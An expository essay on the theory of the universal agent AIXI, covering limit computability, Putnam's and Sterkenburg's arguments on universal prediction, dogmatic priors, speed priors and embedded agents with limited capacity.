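| Embedded agent with the inductor, Meulemans and colleagues | Universes with a limited number of questions per bit | One prior for all agents | Inductor exists but is not computable |

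## What an uncomputable ideal says about agents that can be built

Every agent that anyone can build is computable, so AIXI can guide its design only indirectly. Researchers disagree about what an ideal needs to be useful for this purpose, and about whether the theory still holds when a computable prior replaces the universal one.

### What convergence guarantees

Leike and Hutter say an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. ε-optimal AIXI meets this condition, as do the agents that use a reflective oracle.

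But convergence doesn't restrict what a program does in any fixed amount of time. If a program's guesses converge to a nearly optimal action, they still converge to it when the program is changed to output "do nothing" for its first 10¹⁰⁰ steps. No physical computer could run the changed program long enough for it to output anything else.

A program also cannot always calculate how long to wait, because the 1/9 proof shows that for some universal machines no computable policy stays close to the optimum.

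A stronger guarantee is possible before the agent's first cycle, because there is no need yet to divide by the probability of a history. A program can then compute lower bounds that converge to the expected reward of any finite plan. It can search through all such plans and keep the one with the highest bound so far. If it has found a bound of 0.62 for one plan after a day and 0.65 for another after a week, the second plan is worth at least 0.65. The highest bound never falls, and it converges to AIXI's value. But the program can't determine whether that value is 0.66 or 0.95, and a plan that is nearly optimal at the start may still do badly after an unlikely history.

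In practice, AIXI has influenced the design of agents that don't converge to it. Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW six years before Leike and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI is limit computable. With its context depth fixed, MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't converge to AIXI however long it computes. Its designers borrowed AIXI's combination of a mixture and expectimax planning, and replaced each part with something they could run. An ideal can evidently suggest a design even if no program converges to it, so limit computability seems too strict as a condition for being useful. It is more convincing as a reason to choose between definitions, such as the recursive and iterative values.

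### Putnam's two conditions

Carnap had tried to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam regarded any such definition as the design of a learning machine, and in 1963 he set two conditions for an ideal one. If the data follow a computable pattern, the machine must, from some point on, give each correct next symbol a probability above one half. The machine must also be computable, or at least let us compute how many more confirming cases will raise the probability above one half. Putnam showed that no machine of Carnap's kind can meet both conditions, using the same diagonal construction that defeats a computable version of M.

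One of Putnam's examples was a law that prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted his system to learn only laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Context tree weighting learns laws of this kind, so the predictor in MC-AIXI-CTW is close to what Carnap had in mind. It would fail to learn Putnam's law, and can't count to a thousand, because it predicts from only a limited number of recent symbols.

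Putnam thought that ordinary science could meet both conditions. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each point they accept the earliest proposal that fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually accept it permanently. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) builds on a reply by Kevin Kelly and colleagues to show that this comparison with Bayesian learning is unfair, because the scientists' method is computable only if one doesn't count the source of the proposals. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so a source that eventually proposes every one of them must be incomputable. A Bayesian with access to the same source would do equally well. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every method of learning, including the one he preferred.

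### The best of all predictors

M meets Putnam's first condition by giving up the second. Sterkenburg considers two reasons for calling it universal anyway.

One is that its hypotheses might cover every way the world could be. He rejects this because it assumes that the world is computable, or semicomputable, and that assumption needs its own justification.

The other reason comes from treating the hypotheses as rival predictors. Suppose each predictor loses log₂(1/q) bits whenever it gives probability q to the symbol that occurs. If a rival has a weight of 2^(−100) in the mixture, M's total loss exceeds that rival's by at most 100 bits, on data of any length and from any source. If every possible predictor were in the class, M's total loss would exceed that of any one of them by at most a constant.

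Sterkenburg finds that this argument fails too. A predictor has to output the probability of the next symbol given the past, and for M this conditional probability is only limit computable. If limit computability is acceptable for M, it must also be acceptable for M's rivals. But one can use a halting oracle to construct a sequence in which every symbol has a probability of at most 0.51 under M. This sequence is limit computable, so a limit-computable rival can predict it with certainty and incur no loss, while M loses about one bit per symbol forever. The same problem arises at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

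This also weakens Leike and Hutter's criterion, because any predictor that meets it does badly on some sequence that another such predictor gets entirely right. AIXI's optimality, however, means that no agent has a higher average reward under the weights in ξ, not that AIXI matches every rival in every environment. The choice of weights is therefore crucial.

### Universal within a limited class

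Matching every conceivable predictor may be unnecessary. Researchers who study prediction with expert advice fix a pool of predictors and try to do nearly as well as the best one. For example, a mixture that gives 1,000 experts equal weights loses at most 10 bits more than the best expert, whatever the data. It takes about 1,000 times as long to run as a single expert, and it is computable if the experts are. Context tree weighting and S_Kt also have guarantees for limited classes. The mixture over oracle-computable environments belongs to the class it predicts, but because it is limit computable, it still fails on some limit-computable sequence outside that class.

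This is a good reply to Putnam. If human scientists are computable, they will also fail to learn some computable patterns, and a machine that learns every pattern they could learn would be enough for science. But someone has to choose the class of hypotheses, and Sterkenburg agrees with the philosopher Colin Howson that giving some hypotheses a positive probability and excluding others is an unavoidable inductive assumption.

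The choice also has more lasting effects for computable predictors than for M. Versions of M for different universal machines eventually make nearly the same predictions on computable data, but two computable predictors may never agree. For any computable predictor A, there is a computable sequence on which A never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Let B be a mixture with a weight of 0.99 on A and 0.01 on that sequence. If the sequence occurs, B gives the correct symbol a probability above 99.9% after 20 symbols. B is also computable, so it fails in the same way on another sequence, which a third predictor can learn. No computable predictor is best, because a better one can always be constructed.

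### Priors that enforce a policy

For an agent, even two versions of the universal mixture can lead to permanently different behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how to construct one that makes AIXI follow a chosen computable policy π. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

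ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal, like the one in the 1/9 proof. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If the agent deviates, its value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0099, so AIXI follows π whenever it expects a value of more than 0.01 from doing so.

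Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the agent follows an arbitrary policy π to avoid the punishment it expects for deviating. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns an average of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. When choosing between slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something.

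Another construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions. Every program starts with m additional bits, and the universal machine swaps the two actions in cycle k if the kth bit is 1. These bits are random, so each action is equally likely to be kept or swapped. All sequences of actions then have the same expected consequences, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

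We can exclude some of these machines by requiring that an ordinary machine and the proposed one can each run the other's programs with only a few extra bits. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because ordinary programs need m extra bits, but it doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, an ordinary machine mainly needs extra bits to describe π, and that description is very short if π is the policy of doing nothing.

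The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried to answer this by imagining a random process that moves from one universal machine to another, with short translations more likely than long ones. Stable long-run frequencies for this process would have provided a natural weighting of the machines, but he found that no such stable distribution exists.

### Optimal by whose standard

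AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property seems independent of the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it, even one that does nothing, when the class contains all computable environments.

To see why, suppose that a policy σ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Some environment reproduces the percepts in this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would choose, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

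Legg-Hutter intelligence does distinguish between policies, but it depends on the weights. A policy's score is its average value over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν × V_π(ν), with the sum over all environments ν in the class,

where V_π(ν) is the value of π in ν before the first cycle. This equals the value of π under ξ, so AIXI has the highest score by definition, provided that the score and the agent use the same universal machine.

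AIXI can have almost the lowest intelligence score if its prior and the score use different universal machines. We can bring this about by giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for a policy that does badly, or by changing the score while leaving AIXI alone. For example, suppose the score gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment whose reward is 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For every computable policy, there is also a universal machine that gives it a score within ε of the highest possible. *Bad Universal Priors* therefore concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

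An agent's size also doesn't affect its score. For γ = 0.99, an agent could look up AIXI's action in a table for the first 459 cycles and do nothing afterwards. It would score within 0.01 of AIXI and be computable, although nobody could write down a table of that size.

Weak asymptotic optimality, which BayesExp achieves, doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter still doubt that it is a good standard. Apart from the problem of traps, BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it expects that doing so will be dangerous or lose a lot of reward.

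### Whether a speed prior avoids these problems

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that almost any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions can become dogmatic if we can choose its weights freely. The exception it gives is a class of environments without irreversible mistakes, for an agent whose effective horizon grows without limit. The paper doesn't discuss Schmidhuber's speed priors, which build limited computation into the prior, but the following arguments apply its constructions to them.

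Pareto optimality remains uninformative when the environments are limited to those that a program can compute in polynomial time. The environment in the proof only has to store a finite history and one action, so a program can produce its percepts quickly, and every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in this smaller class too. Scores also still depend on the choice of machine, which can place an agent near the top or the bottom of the scale, because an environment that checks only the agent's first action is quick to compute.

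A speed prior makes some dogmas harder to maintain. The punishing environment loses weight, like the environment that refutes a computable AIXI, because its program has to compute what π would do. If this takes 2ⁿ steps by cycle n, the program needs roughly one more bit of initial advantage over a fast competing program for each further cycle, so any fixed advantage eventually runs out. The program could postpone its checks, but a punishment that arrives thousands of cycles later has little effect on an agent with geometric discounting.

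The guarantee for S_Kt requires a universal machine that can run other machines' programs with at most a polynomial slowdown. When π takes exponential time, this requirement rules out the alternative of building a universal machine that makes every program waste the same amount of time.

The protection therefore covers only policies that are slow to compute. It doesn't protect against a dogma of staying idle, because idling is the quickest policy to compute, as the earlier example of the agent that never acts shows. Replacing the prior also introduces biases, such as a preference for futures that are easy to simulate. The choice of prior affects what the agent will believe and which of its mistakes can last, and computability doesn't determine which choice is right.

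### AIXI as an upper bound

*From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as the end point of a scale of intelligence. AGI and ASI are lower on the scale. The paper describes AGI as roughly equal to a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It notes that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation, and takes this as a sign that intelligence, as measured by the Legg-Hutter score, can keep increasing with computation and data.

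The search over finite plans described above is such an algorithm, so the claim has a sound basis. But the guarantee covers only the reward the program has confirmed. When the program switches to a new plan, the true score may fall, because the old plan may have been worth more than the program had confirmed. *From AGI to ASI* also concedes that brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computation to achieve linear improvements, that agents with a speed prior remain impractical, and that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

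The paper limits the bound to fair comparisons. AIXI starts without any data, so a trained language model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has received the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular benchmark, and AIXI's advantage appears only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

For agents with limited computation, the bound can be extremely loose. Suppose a 1,000-bit program that includes a secret key produces an encrypted stream, one bit per step. M makes at most 1,000 errors predicting it. If the encryption is secure, any predictor that people can run will do no better than guessing and make about 500,000 errors in the first million bits. A speed prior barely changes the bound, since S_Kt makes at most about 1,020 errors. Schmidhuber's proposal limits how long the world takes to compute, but not how long the agent takes to find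 out which program the world is running. The second limit usually matters more for an agent that someone has to build.

*From AGI to ASI* compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide instructions for building a combustion engine. The comparison is apt but overstates AIXI's usefulness as a benchmark. Engineers can calculate the highest efficiency that thermodynamics allows and measure how far an engine falls short of it, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or an agent's distance from it.

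The paper also acknowledges that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggests training a predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This would help against some bad priors. Data that show another agent deviating from π without punishment immediately refute the dogmatic environment, but they don't refute an environment that starts punishing deviations only after the data end. Specifying when punishment starts takes only about 40 extra bits even if the data cover a trillion cycles, so a bad choice of machine could still make such an environment very probable.

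### An agent smaller than its world

Others consider a limited agent's problem fundamentally different from the one AIXI solves. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by making the agent a finite part of an unlimited environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer can in principle make the agent larger than any given environment, and AIXI has no computational limits.

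Lewandowski and colleagues use the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite block of cells could contain an agent, but the rest of the grid is always larger than the block. The researchers prove that such an agent is equivalent to one interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. This brings back the boundary between agent and environment, but the agent now has a limit that making it larger cannot remove.

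Limited memory can change which design is best, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Suppose an agent has to solve a thousand mazes in turn, over and over, but can remember the map of only one. AIXI would remember them all, but the small agent should forget each maze and learn the next. If its designers instead trained it until its behaviour stopped changing and then switched off learning, it would be stuck with a single route for every maze.

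Lewandowski and colleagues replace reward with interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measure how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. By this standard, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity on their synthetic test problem, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as their capacity grew. Nonlinear networks can represent far more functions than linear ones, so being able to represent a solution is evidently different from being able to keep learning.

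But the conclusion about learning depends on the objective. If an agent seeks ordinary reward and one button always gives the maximum, the agent loses no reward by pressing it forever and learning nothing more. Lewandowski and colleagues define a problem in which limited capacity always matters, but not every limited agent faces that problem.

AIXI's performance standard can apply to a small agent even if AIXI's design doesn't. Among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, some program has the highest Legg-Hutter score for a given universal machine. That program may forget and relearn, and it need not resemble a scaled-down AIXI. This definition treats the program as separate from its environment, so it doesn't cover environments that can overwrite the agent's memory. A search procedure can look for the best agent by comparing its current estimates of the scores,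 but it has no general way to tell when the leading candidate is good enough.
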